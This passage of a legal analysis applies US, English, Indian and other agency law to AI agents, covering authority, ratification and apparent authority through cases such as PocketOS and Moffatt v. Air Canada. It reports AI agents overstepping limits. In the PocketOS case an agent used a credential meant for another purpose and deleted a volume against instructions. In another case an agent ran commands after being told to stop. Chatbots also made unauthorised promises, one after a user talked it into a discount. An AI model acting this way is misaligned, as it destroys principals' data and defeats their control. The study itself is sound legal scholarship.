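The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have used a more limited credential. Crane writes that Railway's credentials could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that some could be restricted to a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, since a credential restricted to the staging environment should have stopped the deletion, but Abdelwahab does not describe a stored credential that could only change domains, which is what PocketOS wanted.

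Nobody approved the deletion, so any authority for it had to come from the original task. The best argument that the task gave this authority is that engineers often delete and rebuild parts of a test system. Deleting a test volume might then be incidental to fixing a fault in staging, and the AI agent would have made a permitted kind of change to the wrong volume. When Crane later asked for an explanation, the AI agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

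The case that the AI agent exceeded its authority is stronger. It used a credential that PocketOS had created for something else, and its instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool that tracks changes to code, so read literally, the rule did not cover storage. But a reasonable engineer would not conclude that deleting a whole volume was fine because the rule named only less serious examples. In its explanation, the agent also wrote "you never asked me to delete anything". The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but both companies' accounts support what it said about PocketOS's request.

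An approval request might not have helped much. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers. If the AI agent, while working in staging, had asked an engineer to approve deleting that volume, the engineer could reasonably have taken it for a test volume. The engineer would have approved the exact command that ran, but PocketOS could still have argued that it had approved only the deletion of test data.

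Crane first restored the system from a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the rest. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website, and it has since extended this to deletions requested by software. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes Railway's explanation as an apparent admission of some fault.

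### Whether software can enforce limits better than law

Desai and Riedl argue that software can control an AI agent more firmly than law controls a person. A person who exceeds their authority may be held liable afterwards, but that threat does not always stop them. An AI agent has to work through application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another. If the API does not accept a request, the agent cannot carry it out. Even a simple order, such as two pints of blueberries at no more than $4 a pint, goes through only if the shop's system accepts it.

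This is convincing for limits that a computer can check. If the distributor's payment system had rejected every order above $50,000, the $240,000 pump order would have failed, regardless of how the AI agent arrived at the figure.

The shop's cooperation offers less protection. A supplier has little reason to refuse an order for ten times too many pumps, especially if it doesn't know how many the buyer needs. Railway's API also accepted the request it received. It enforced the credential's technical limits correctly, but those limits were much wider than PocketOS had intended. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that current technical standards can show that a system let an AI agent act, but not whether anyone with the legal power to agree had validly done so.

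Instructions written in ordinary language are even weaker. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The AI agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. A principal who said this to a legal agent would have revoked the agent's authority at once.

Desai and Riedl could fairly reply that PocketOS shows what happens when companies set technical limits badly. A narrower credential or a delay before deletion would have prevented most of the damage. But some limits depend on purpose and are hard to turn into settings. A computer can check whether an order is below $50,000, but it can't easily check whether storage is "unused", because that depends on why someone is keeping it. Desai and Riedl themselves accept that nobody can specify every instruction exactly for an AI agent working in the real world.

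### Did "remove unused storage" cover the customer's records?

In Action B, the software company would want to argue that the employee's approval covered the deletion, so its AI agent had done what the distributor asked. It could point out that "storage" includes files, that "remove" means delete, and that someone had to decide which files were unused. The distributor left that choice to the AI agent and gave it access to the customer's records without excluding them. If nobody had opened the records for two years, treating them as unused might have been a reasonable mistake, like paying for the most expensive courier. The argument would be stronger if the employee had approved similar clean-ups before and the distributor had accepted the results.

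The distributor would rely on the word "unused". Businesses keep many records that they rarely open, such as contracts and tax documents, because they may need them later. A reasonable person would know this and would not risk a customer's only copy to save storage space. The deletion cost the customer $900,000 and nobody could undo it, so anyone in doubt should have asked first. The distributor could also argue that the employee had no authority to approve deleting a customer's property. The $50,000 limit applies to spending and does not settle that question.

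On these facts, the distributor has the better argument. Three general words are a weak basis for permission to destroy something valuable that belongs to someone else. The result would probably be different if the approval screen had listed the customer's folder by name and the employee's job had included managing customer data. A list of codes the employee didn't understand would help the software company much less.

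### What changes if the action was not authorised

This mainly affects contracts. If the distributor authorised only 400 pumps, the supplier cannot rely on actual authority to make it pay for 4,000. The supplier would need another basis, such as apparent authority or the employee's approval the next morning. The AI agent cannot pay, so the loss falls on one of the people or companies involved.

Whether the employee stayed within their authority can also affect who pays their legal costs. Under section 8.09, legal agents must stay within their actual authority. Desai and Riedl note that when an agent does so, the principal must cover legal costs that arise from the agent's work. If approving storage clean-ups was part of the employee's job, the distributor may have to pay for the employee's defence in Action B.

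A lack of authority seldom defeats a tort claim, because vicarious liability does not require the employer to have authorised the particular act. The distributor can also be liable for its own carelessness in setting up or supervising the AI agent. Blycha and colleagues argue that, after several published incidents, deployers should expect that an AI agent may exceed its instructions and do something irreversible.

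The distributor's best argument on authority could therefore hurt it in the customer's lawsuit. If the distributor proves that it never allowed anyone to delete live records, the customer can ask why it gave the AI agent the power to delete them.

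## Testing whether a later approval ratified the action

The distributor in Action A never authorised an order for 4,000 pumps, but its employee marked the order approved the next morning. The supplier can argue that this approval ratified the order. If it did, the distributor owes the full $240,000, as if it had authorised the order from the start.

The main American rules are in sections 4.01 to 4.08 of the Restatement. Ratification applies only to an act that somebody did, or claimed to do, as the principal's legal agent. The principal must agree to the whole transaction before it is too late, and must have legal capacity and know the material facts when agreeing. Disputes over approval screens will probably centre on what the principal knew, because the click itself is easy to prove.

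### What counts as agreement

A principal can ratify an action by saying it agrees, or by acting in a way that makes sense only if it does. The Ninth Circuit's *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc.* (2019) repeats an example from the Restatement. A used-car salesperson with no authority to speak publicly for the dealer defames a competitor on television, and the dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating the salesperson on the appearance.

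Keeping the benefit of an act can also ratify it. Under the California statute in Public.Law's *CA Civ Code Section 2310*, accepting or retaining the benefit "with notice thereof" ratifies the act if spoken permission would have been enough to authorize it beforehand. But DeMott points out that keeping the benefit is weak evidence of ratification if the principal has a separate right to it.

Silence is harder to interpret. According to DeMott, a principal who learns of the act and says nothing has not agreed to it by silence alone, even if the principal knows every material fact. Silence can amount to agreement if earlier dealings have taught the outsider to expect an objection when something is wrong. Under North Carolina's pattern jury instruction (2019), a principal who knows the facts but stays quiet in case the deal turns out to be profitable is bound unless it rejects the whole deal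 within a reasonable time. If an AI agent reports an order in a log that nobody opens, the company's silence is very weak evidence of agreement. The evidence is stronger if a manager reads the entry and leaves the goods in the warehouse for two months.

DeMott reports that in the United States and England, a principal can ratify an action without notifying the outsider or the legal agent. German law requires notice to one of them, and Dutch law requires notice to the outsider. Under the American rule, an "approved" mark in the distributor's own software could therefore ratify an order even if the supplier first learned of the mark during a lawsuit.

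The agreement must concern the act in question. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case that DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled a client's car-accident claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund that compensates clients. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. The court held that this did not clearly follow, since none of the paperwork the client signed mentioned approving the settlement. By the same reasoning, clicking "mark all as reviewed" on a list of orders is weak evidence that someone adopted each one.

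### When it is too late to ratify

Ratification takes effect from the date of the original act, so a ratified pump order counts as a contract from the day the AI agent sent it, even if the approval came a week later.

DeMott compares the power to ratify with an option that the principal can use after seeing how the market has moved. Suppose the market price of the pumps rises from $60 to $75 after the order. By ratifying, the distributor gets 3,600 extra pumps for $54,000 less than they are now worth. If the price falls instead, the distributor can disown the order.

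Under section 4.05, the supplier can protect itself by withdrawing before the distributor ratifies. English law does not allow this, because ratification takes effect from the original date and overrides the withdrawal, but the distributor must still ratify within a reasonable time. German law lets the supplier demand an answer, and the distributor's failure to reply within two weeks counts as a refusal.

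Section 4.05 also protects outsiders when events have made ratification unfair to them. For example, if an AI agent sells its user's warehouse without permission and the building then burns down, the user cannot hold the buyer to the sale by ratifying it.

The principal must also have legal capacity. DeMott explains that in the United States a principal who existed at the time of the act needs capacity only when ratifying, while English law requires it both then and when ratifying. A start-up therefore cannot ratify an office lease that its founders' AI agent signed before the company existed. It would need a new agreement with the landlord.

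### Accepting the whole transaction

Section 4.07 prevents a principal from ratifying only the attractive part of a deal. The Arkansas Supreme Court stated the rule earlier in *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Adv. Co*: "with the benefits, he must take the burdens". Under this rule, the distributor could not ratify the purchase of 400 of the 4,000 pumps and return the rest unless the supplier agreed to a smaller contract.

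Ratifying a contract also makes the principal answerable for how the legal agent obtained it. Suppose the AI agent got the $60 price by falsely telling the supplier that the distributor buys 50,000 pumps a year. If the distributor ratifies the order, it takes on the legal consequences of that false statement. This could be a serious risk with AI agents that negotiate, because an approval summary may include the price but not the conversation that produced it.

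### What the principal has to know

Under section 4.06, a principal who ratifies an action without knowing material facts is not bound by the ratification, unless they knew they lacked that knowledge.

Suppose the approval screen had wrongly shown 400 pumps for $24,000. An employee who approved that order would have believed they had all the facts, so the approval would not ratify an order for 4,000. If the screen had instead warned that the software could not confirm the quantity, and the employee had approved without checking, they would have known just as little about the real order but would have accepted the risk of being wrong.

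Few people will admit in court that they knew they lacked relevant facts when they ratified an action. A comment to section 4.06 therefore lets a judge or jury infer that a principal knew this if the principal was aware of facts that would have made a reasonable person investigate, but ratified without investigating. The Ninth Circuit calls ratifying in this way wilful ignorance.

The Restatement illustrates this with a legal agent who buys a chandelier without authority. The principal knows it came from an old building and accepts the purchase without inspecting the chandelier. If it needs expensive rewiring, the principal has accepted that risk.

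In a second illustration, the representative could be a sales chatbot. A customer writes that it is increasing its order because of the seller's new return policy and better product quality. The seller knows it has changed neither its return policy nor its product, but ratifies the contract anyway. By doing so, it accepts the risk that its representative misled the customer.

Jury instructions can be stricter than these comments. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for federal trials, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, which reproduces a California instruction, also requires the defendant to have learned all the material facts before approving, although a jury may infer approval from conduct.

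Read literally, the federal instruction does not allow ratification by silence or wilful ignorance. But its commentary cites only cases from 1963 and 1974, and the Ninth Circuit has since accepted that either can amount to ratification. The supplier's lawyer would ask the judge to add the newer rule, while the distributor's lawyer would want to keep the instruction as it stands.

### Wilful ignorance in two phone cases

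Two decisions show how much a company must know before a court will treat it as wilfully ignorant. Both arose under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law that restricts automated calls and texts to mobile phones without the recipient's consent.

The first case is the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018). In December 2011, Flemming Kristensen received an unwanted text offering a loan of up to $5,000. The sender, AC Referral, found potential borrowers for a marketing firm called Click Media. Click Media supplied leads to another marketing company, LeadPile, which sold them to three payday lenders. Kristensen sued the lenders and both marketing companies, arguing that they had ratified the texts by accepting the resulting business.

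All five defendants won without a trial. AC Referral had no contract with LeadPile or the lenders and had never heard of them, so it could not have acted, or claimed to act, on their behalf. AC Referral was Click Media's legal agent, but Click Media did not know that the texts were illegal. Its contract allowed text-message marketing and required AC Referral to obey the law, and the court held that knowing about such a common form of marketing was no reason to investigate. In 2012 and 2013, Click Media contacted AC Referral about allegedly unlawful texts, but this was after the period covered by the lawsuit.

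In *Henderson*, a year later, the company had received more warnings. Shyriaa Henderson had stopped repaying a student loan owned by USA Funds, which had hired Navient to manage its loans. Navient had hired five debt collection companies, and they began calling Henderson. Henderson said the calls came every 30 to 40 minutes, to a number Henderson had never given the lender.

USA Funds had no contract with the collectors, but it audited them. In audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010, it found that they had called numbers that borrowers had not agreed to. It recorded "improper collection practices" and recommended corrections. It also knew borrowers had sued some of the collectors over their calls. Navient kept using the same collectors, USA Funds did not object, and loan payments kept coming in.

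Two of the three judges in *Henderson* held that a jury could find that USA Funds had ratified the illegal calls, either because it knew about them and accepted their proceeds or because it knew enough to investigate and chose not to. They contrasted USA Funds with the security-system manufacturers in *Hodgin v. UTC*, a 2018 case in another federal appeals court. Those manufacturers had investigated complaints about their retailers' calls and eventually dropped the offenders. The judges sent *Henderson* back to the trial court without deciding whether USA Funds had ratified the calls.

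Judge Jay Bybee dissented. The audits had found calls to wrong numbers, but nothing showed that the collectors had obtained those numbers by searching databases and then dialled them automatically, which was the illegal combination. USA Funds had also reported problems to Navient and asked for corrections, which Bybee considered the opposite of approval. He thought the majority's approach effectively imposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, on anyone who knew that an industry sometimes broke the law.

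Bybee's objection matters for AI agents because every deployer knows that these agents sometimes make mistakes. If that general knowledge were enough for ratification, approving anything an agent had done would mean accepting whatever errors it contained. *Kristensen* weighs against this result, since a company does not have to investigate merely because it knows its representative is doing an ordinary kind of work. Knowledge of specific errors from a deployer's own records is different. If the distributor's monthly reports had shown three orders with the wrong quantity, and it had kept accepting deliveries without changing anything, its position would be much closer to that of USA Funds.

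The dissent also shows how audits can hurt a company, because checking its AI agent's work creates evidence that it knew of problems. Dropping the checks would not solve this, because the majority treated USA Funds' lack of monitoring and open-ended instructions as further signs of wilful ignorance. *Hodgin* suggests that it is safer to act on what the checks find.

### What a hurried click shows

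A click on "approve" is good evidence that the person agreed to something, but much weaker evidence of what they knew, particularly if they had 180 requests to answer that day.

The closest case may be *The Work Connection, Inc. v. Universal Forest Products, Inc.*, decided by the Minnesota Court of Appeals in 2002. A staffing agency supplied temporary workers to a company that made fence panels. The agency's timecards stated on the front that the customer accepted the terms on the back, which required the customer to cover the agency's losses from certain injuries. The company's staff signed the cards every week to confirm the hours. When a temporary worker lost three fingers to a saw, the agency paid $75,207.90 in workers' compensation and tried to recover it from the company.

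The agency argued that the company had ratified its employees' signatures by keeping the benefit of the workers' labour. The court disagreed because the company did not know that the cards contained the clause, even though the terms had been on paper in its office for months.

The decision is unpublished, which limits its value as a precedent, and some of its facts favoured the company. The agency had advertised its workers as insured and had never pointed out the clause. People also do not expect a timecard to contain a promise to cover someone else's losses, whereas an approval screen for a purchase exists mainly to show the terms.

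Suppose the screen clearly shows 4,000 pumps and $240,000, and the employee clicks without reading. A court could infer that the employee read it, since knowledge is usually proved by circumstantial evidence. Even if the employee could prove otherwise, an employee who knew the details were on the screen and chose not to look has a weak argument that they didn't realize they lacked knowledge. The Minnesota court itself noted the general rule that people cannot escape a contract by saying they did not read it before signing.

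If the details are behind a link, the result is less certain. An employee who has opened the link for every previous large order but skips it this time probably knows what they are missing. An employee who sees "Routine restock complete" has little reason to open anything. Software records can help by showing whether the person opened the details and how long the screen was visible. Four seconds on a twelve-page contract would be strong evidence that the approver did not know its terms, but it might also suggest that they knew they had not read them.

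The AI agent's own records also complicate the question of what the distributor knew. In Action A, the figure of 4,000 was presumably somewhere in the distributor's systems from the moment the order went out. The law often treats a company as knowing what its employees know, but an AI agent is not an employee or any other kind of legal agent. A number that no human has read is more like an unopened letter. Failing to read it may show carelessness, but the number's presence in the records should not count as the actual knowledge that section 4.06 requires.

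### Whether anyone can ratify what software did

Section 4.03 limits ratification to acts by someone who "acted or purported to act as an agent". *Kristensen* shows that courts enforce this limit. A program cannot be a legal agent, so the distributor could argue that it cannot ratify its AI agent's order, just as it could not ratify a printer's misprint.

No court appears to have ruled on this objection or applied ratification to an AI agent's act. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying*, an April 2026 article by the law firm Venable, says that American courts have not directly addressed how traditional agency rules apply to AI agents, but it assumes that a company could ratify an AI agent's unauthorised act by accepting it or leaving it unchallenged.

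The supplier could answer the objection by arguing that the person at the distributor who set the AI agent to buy pumps was the distributor's legal agent. If the software was only that person's tool, the order was their own act, carried out beyond their authority, and the distributor can ratify it. This argument fits a purchase that an identifiable employee started, but it fits less well when an AI agent watches stock levels and orders on its own under settings that a former employee chose two years ago.

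The supplier might also argue that the AI agent purported to act for the distributor, because the order named the distributor as the buyer. *Henderson* gives this some support, because the majority held that ratification can create a new agency relationship if the one who acted "is not an agent but pretends to be". The Ninth Circuit kept that statement when it amended the opinion in May 2019, and explained that an earlier, seemingly conflicting decision was about California law. But the debt collectors in *Henderson* were companies, which can be legal agents, and a program cannot be one.

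The supplier may not need ratification. If the AI agent is merely the distributor's tool, its order was the distributor's own message, sent by mistake. The later approval could then matter under ordinary contract law. For example, if the distributor replies "approved" to the supplier's order confirmation, the two may have made a new agreement. But that agreement would normally start on the date it was made, and the supplier would still have to be willing to sell on those terms.

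Estoppel may also prevent a principal from denying ratification. Under section 4.08, this can happen when the principal led an outsider to reasonably believe it had ratified the action, and the outsider changed position as a result. A supplier that received an "order approved" email and then built 4,000 pumps could make this argument. A court might apply general estoppel rules even if the software did not count as a legal agent, because those rules protect people who rely on an appearance that someone else created.

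The objection is sound as a reading of the Restatement, but it should rarely decide who pays. A company that knowingly sells the goods its AI agent ordered will have trouble persuading any court that it owes nothing for them because a program placed the order.

### English and Indian law

English law adds a restriction that could matter when an AI agent does not disclose whom it is buying for. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v. Durant* (1901), a corn merchant named Roberts had permission to buy wheat jointly with Keighley, Maxsted up to a certain price. He bought at a higher price and in his own name, though he privately intended the purchase for both of them. Keighley, Maxsted agreed to the purchase afterwards but failed to take the wheat, and the seller sued. The House of Lords held that Keighley, Maxsted could not have ratified the contract, because Roberts had never told the seller that he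 was acting for anyone else.

The older American Restatement had a similar limit, but DeMott explains that the 2006 version lets a principal ratify even if the outsider did not know a principal existed. The drafters thought such a principal should be free to choose whether to ratify. *Ratification and Undisclosed Principals* (1989) had proposed basing the rule on the rights and duties that such principals already have under contracts they authorised.

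Suppose an AI shopping agent buys through an account in its developer's name, as Amazon says Perplexity's once did, and spends more than the user allowed. The seller has no sign that anyone but the developer is the buyer. Assuming software's acts can be ratified, the user could ratify the purchase under the American rule but not under *Keighley*.

India's Contract Act of 1872 also allows ratification by words or conduct. Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, suggests that users might ratify an AI agent's unauthorised share purchase if they learn of it and take the benefit. Under Section 198, a ratification is invalid if the person's knowledge of the facts is "materially defective". Under Section 199, ratifying one unauthorised act ratifies the whole transaction it belonged to, as under the American rule (LawX, *Section 199 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*). The Act defines an agent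 as a "person", so the objection about software arises in India too.

If the principal does not ratify, the outcome under Indian law depends on whether the authorised part of the deal can be separated from the rest. In Patel's example, a user sets a limit of ₹50,000 for office supplies and the AI agent spends ₹200,000 on one item. That purchase cannot be divided, so on Patel's reading the user is not liable for it. In the Act's own example, a legal agent authorised to buy 500 sheep buys 500 sheep and 200 lambs for a single price, and the principal may reject the whole deal. Pumps at $60 each are easier to divide, so an Indian court might hold the distributor to the 400 it had authorised.

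Patel warns that relying heavily on ratification would leave companies unsure whether a deal is binding until the principal accepts or rejects it. This is a fair concern about AI agents that trade all day, because a company could have hundreds of orders awaiting review, and its suppliers would not know which ones it might later reject.

### The pump order

In Action A, the employee's click probably did not ratify the order, for two separate reasons.

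The employee could not commit the distributor to a $240,000 purchase because their authority stopped at $50,000. The distributor is the principal, so the approval has to come from someone authorized to give it on the distributor's behalf. Since the employee could not have approved the order beforehand, their approval the next morning should not ratify it either. That approval could still matter if a manager with enough authority learned the details and let it stand.

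Second, the employee did not know the quantity. The price per pump was fixed, so the quantity determined the total cost and was therefore a material fact.

The supplier's best reply is that a purchase summary without a quantity is visibly incomplete, so anyone who approves one must know that something is missing, much like the buyer who did not inspect the chandelier. The distributor can answer that the employee knew the company needed 400 pumps and assumed the AI agent had ordered that many. If so, a missing number in a routine summary would be no more alarming than Click Media's use of text messages.

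On the facts given, the distributor has the better argument. Its argument would be weaker if the summary had shown the $240,000 total, because a buyer who expected to pay $24,000 should have stopped to ask. Earlier mistakes by the same AI agent would also help the supplier. But wilful ignorance would not raise the employee's spending limit.

Now suppose the 4,000 pumps arrive with an invoice. The purchasing director, who can approve orders of any size, reads it, realises what happened and tells the sales staff to sell the 3,600 extra pumps. The staff sell them for $70 each, bringing in $252,000.

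The distributor has now almost certainly ratified the order. The director knew the quantity and the price, had the authority to accept them, and treated the pumps as the distributor's own. The distributor owes the supplier $240,000 and keeps the $36,000 profit on the surplus. If the extra pumps, which cost $216,000, had sold for only $45 each, the distributor would have received $162,000 and had to bear the $54,000 loss. It could not ratify the order for only the pumps it managed to sell.

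The result might be different if the distributor had first rejected the order in writing and asked the supplier to collect the surplus. If the supplier ignored the request and storage costs were rising, the distributor might sell the pumps on the supplier's behalf and set the money aside. There would then be a reason for the sale other than consent to the order. That explanation would be much less convincing if the distributor sold the pumps before sending the written rejection.

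DeMott explains that ratification also normally releases the legal agent from the principal's claims, so the distributor might lose any claim against the employee who set up the purchase. An exception applies if the principal ratifies only to avoid a loss. In a 1907 California case on which the Restatement based an illustration, a legal agent lent the principal's money without authority and the borrower became insolvent. The principal could try to recover the money from the borrower without giving up its claim against the legal agent. A distributor that sold the pumps at $45 because it had no better way to limit its loss could make a similar argument.

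## Asking whether an outsider could rely on apparent authority

The pump supplier in Action A saw an order for 4,000 pumps in the distributor's name, but never saw the distributor's instructions to its AI agent. Even if nobody authorised or ratified the order, the supplier can argue that the distributor's own conduct made it look authorised.

### What the outsider has to prove

Under section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys to others that the person has this authority. The outsider has to prove that the principal made the manifestation, that it led to the belief, and that the belief was reasonable.

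Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed, while apparent authority depends on what the outsider reasonably believed. Apparent authority is easier to apply to software in this respect, because a court need not decide what an AI agent understood.

The appearance of authority must come from the principal. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* (2025), a model instruction for federal juries, it "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If the distributor's AI agent tells a supplier that it may spend $240,000, the message does not establish apparent authority by itself. The supplier must point to something the distributor did, such as opening the account from which the order came.

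The instruction also requires the outsider to have relied on the appearance of authority to its detriment, which section 2.03 of the Restatement does not. A supplier that had accepted the order but not yet built or shipped anything might therefore win under the Restatement but lose under the instruction.

A manifestation can be as simple as giving someone a job. Barnes (2021) quotes Judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1891 that when a principal employs an agent, the public naturally "understand him to have given the agent certain powers". Private limits on those powers do not change what the public sees. Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026) describes the same rule in Australian law, where a company's internal policies and instructions are irrelevant unless outsiders know of them.

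Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. Under section 3.11, it ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. If a distributor forbids its AI agent to buy more but leaves its supplier accounts open, it should tell the suppliers about the ban.

### The employee's approval and the AI agent itself

Apparent authority applies most easily to the employee who approves an order. Suppose a supplier refuses to ship until its website shows a named buyer's approval. The distributor has given the employee a login and the job of approving orders, and the supplier cannot see the $50,000 limit. The employee is a person and a legal agent, so section 2.03 applies directly. But if the approval exists only in the distributor's own software, the supplier never sees it and cannot have relied on it.

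It is less clear that an AI agent can have apparent authority. Section 2.03 covers "an agent or other actor", so the doctrine can apply to someone who was never a legal agent. But under section 3.05, any "person" may be empowered to act for another, and software is not a person. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) deals with this by treating a chatbot as the company's instrumentality and using apparent authority only as an analogy. The more a company presents its chatbot as an official channel, the more likely a court is to treat the chatbot's statements as the company's own.

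Estoppel may help an outsider if a court rejects the analogy. Under section 2.05, a company can be liable if it knew that people wrongly believed a transaction was authorized, knew that they might act on that belief, and took no reasonable steps to correct it. For example, a shop that learns on Monday that its chatbot is inventing discounts, but leaves it running until Friday, would have difficulty defending claims from customers who bought on Thursday.

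An outsider cannot rely on apparent authority if it does not know that a principal exists, as when an AI shopping agent buys through its developer's account. Section 2.06 partly fills this gap. A hidden principal cannot rely on private instructions that gave the legal agent less authority than the seller would reasonably have assumed if it had known about the principal.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

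The best-known case about relying on a company's software, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), did not use apparent authority. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same message linked to a page that excluded claims after travel.

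Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for the refund within a week, but Air Canada refused it. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Taken literally, this argument would also have freed the airline from responsibility for its human staff. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, including one by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, attribute the separate-entity argument to Air Canada, but the phrase was Rivers's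 description of the airline's vaguer claim.

Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance by the other person and a resulting loss. Rivers held that Air Canada owed its customer a duty and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. The airline also cited its contract terms but never produced them, so this defence failed. Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees.

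The decision is a weak precedent. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. In a message to colleagues, the legal academic Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

### Whether apparent authority would give the same result

Apparent authority probably would have made Air Canada liable in *Moffatt*. The airline put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, and Moffatt believed that the chatbot had authority to state the refund rules. Air Canada's best reply would have been that the chatbot linked to the correct page, but Rivers, the tribunal member, had already considered that page and still found the reliance reasonable. The damages would also have been the same, since the tribunal measured the loss against the bereavement fare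 that the chatbot had offered.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. If a company instead had records of thorough testing, it might defeat a negligence claim over a rare error. Those records would not defeat a claim based on apparent authority, because that claim depends on what the company showed its customers.

Apparent authority helps an outsider only if the software's words amount to a promise or a contract term. If a chatbot gives a traveller the wrong visa rules, there is no promise to enforce, and the natural claim is negligent misrepresentation.

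Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that courts should hold businesses to their chatbots' promises through apparent authority. The business chooses the chatbot, sets its rules and can monitor it, while a customer relying on a promise cannot check whether it is authorised. This is a good argument about where the risk should fall. Hinojosa also says that existing doctrine covers the case without expansion, but does not address the Restatement's requirement that an actor with apparent authority be a person.

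Courts elsewhere have relied on other legal grounds. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled in a case that the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had brought against Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine business run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The judgment, which the association published, quotes the chatbot on the business's website as saying that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that the court prohibited the false claims under unfair competition law and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party.

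The ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision at that time. The firm thinks courts may be moving towards strict liability for what a company's chatbot states on its own website.

### Disclaimers and implausible promises

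A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion in a case reported by Li (2026) in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. A user surnamed Liang asked an AI platform about a university and received the wrong location for its main campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot wrote that it would pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court held that AI cannot express a legally recognised intention, so the output was not an offer from the company. It also counted the platform's warnings about possible errors in the company's favour. Neither side appealed.

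The result is easier to defend than the first reason for it. If promises generated by software were never binding, a shop could disown every sale that its website confirmed automatically. A better reason is that no sensible user would think a company had authorised its chatbot to bet 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus.

Whether the promise is plausible matters in ordinary sales too. Hinojosa describes a small British business whose customer spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and then raise it to 80%. The chatbot produced a coupon code, which the checkout system rejected. The customer then paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The customer knew how the discount was obtained and had seen the checkout reject the code, so they could hardly have reasonably believed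 that the business had agreed to the discount.

Harris (2026), in *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot*, reports that Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto to buy back a 2021 car that needed major repairs. Text messages from "Quinn at BMW Toronto" led to an offer, which the dealership withdrew, blaming its chatbot. It later honoured the offer, according to Supercar Blondie's *Canada BMW dealership honors 'too good to be true' $27,162.79 deal*. No court ruled on the dispute, but Giacomelli would have had a strong case because the offer was generous but not absurd, buying used cars is a dealership's normal business, and the messages came in reply to an inquiry on its own system.

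Some businesses honour such mistakes without a dispute. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who used AI tools to run a sales website. When the software quoted wrong prices, the entrepreneur charged customers the quoted prices.

Disclaimers affect whether the outsider's belief was reasonable. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" warns about accuracy but gives the customer little idea which promises the company will keep. A customer who has seen a notice beside the chat box that "this assistant cannot agree prices or refunds" will struggle to claim that the assistant appeared to have that authority. The notice would have less effect if the company regularly honoured prices that the assistant had agreed, because customers could then reasonably rely on that conduct rather than the notice. Hinojosa would not let companies rely on standard disclaimers at all when the chatbot speaks for the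 business. That seems too broad, since a company is entitled to tell outsiders which people or systems they should not rely on.

### Contracts that software makes without a human

For contracts, an outsider may not need apparent authority. American statutes already let software make a contract for the person who uses it.

The main statute is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the resulting terms. A program and a human can also form a contract.

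Under Section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side can prove this in any way, including from the circumstances. One example in the official commentary is close to Action A. A company programs its computer to order goods when stock reaches certain levels, and an order the computer sends with the company's name on it is attributable to the company.

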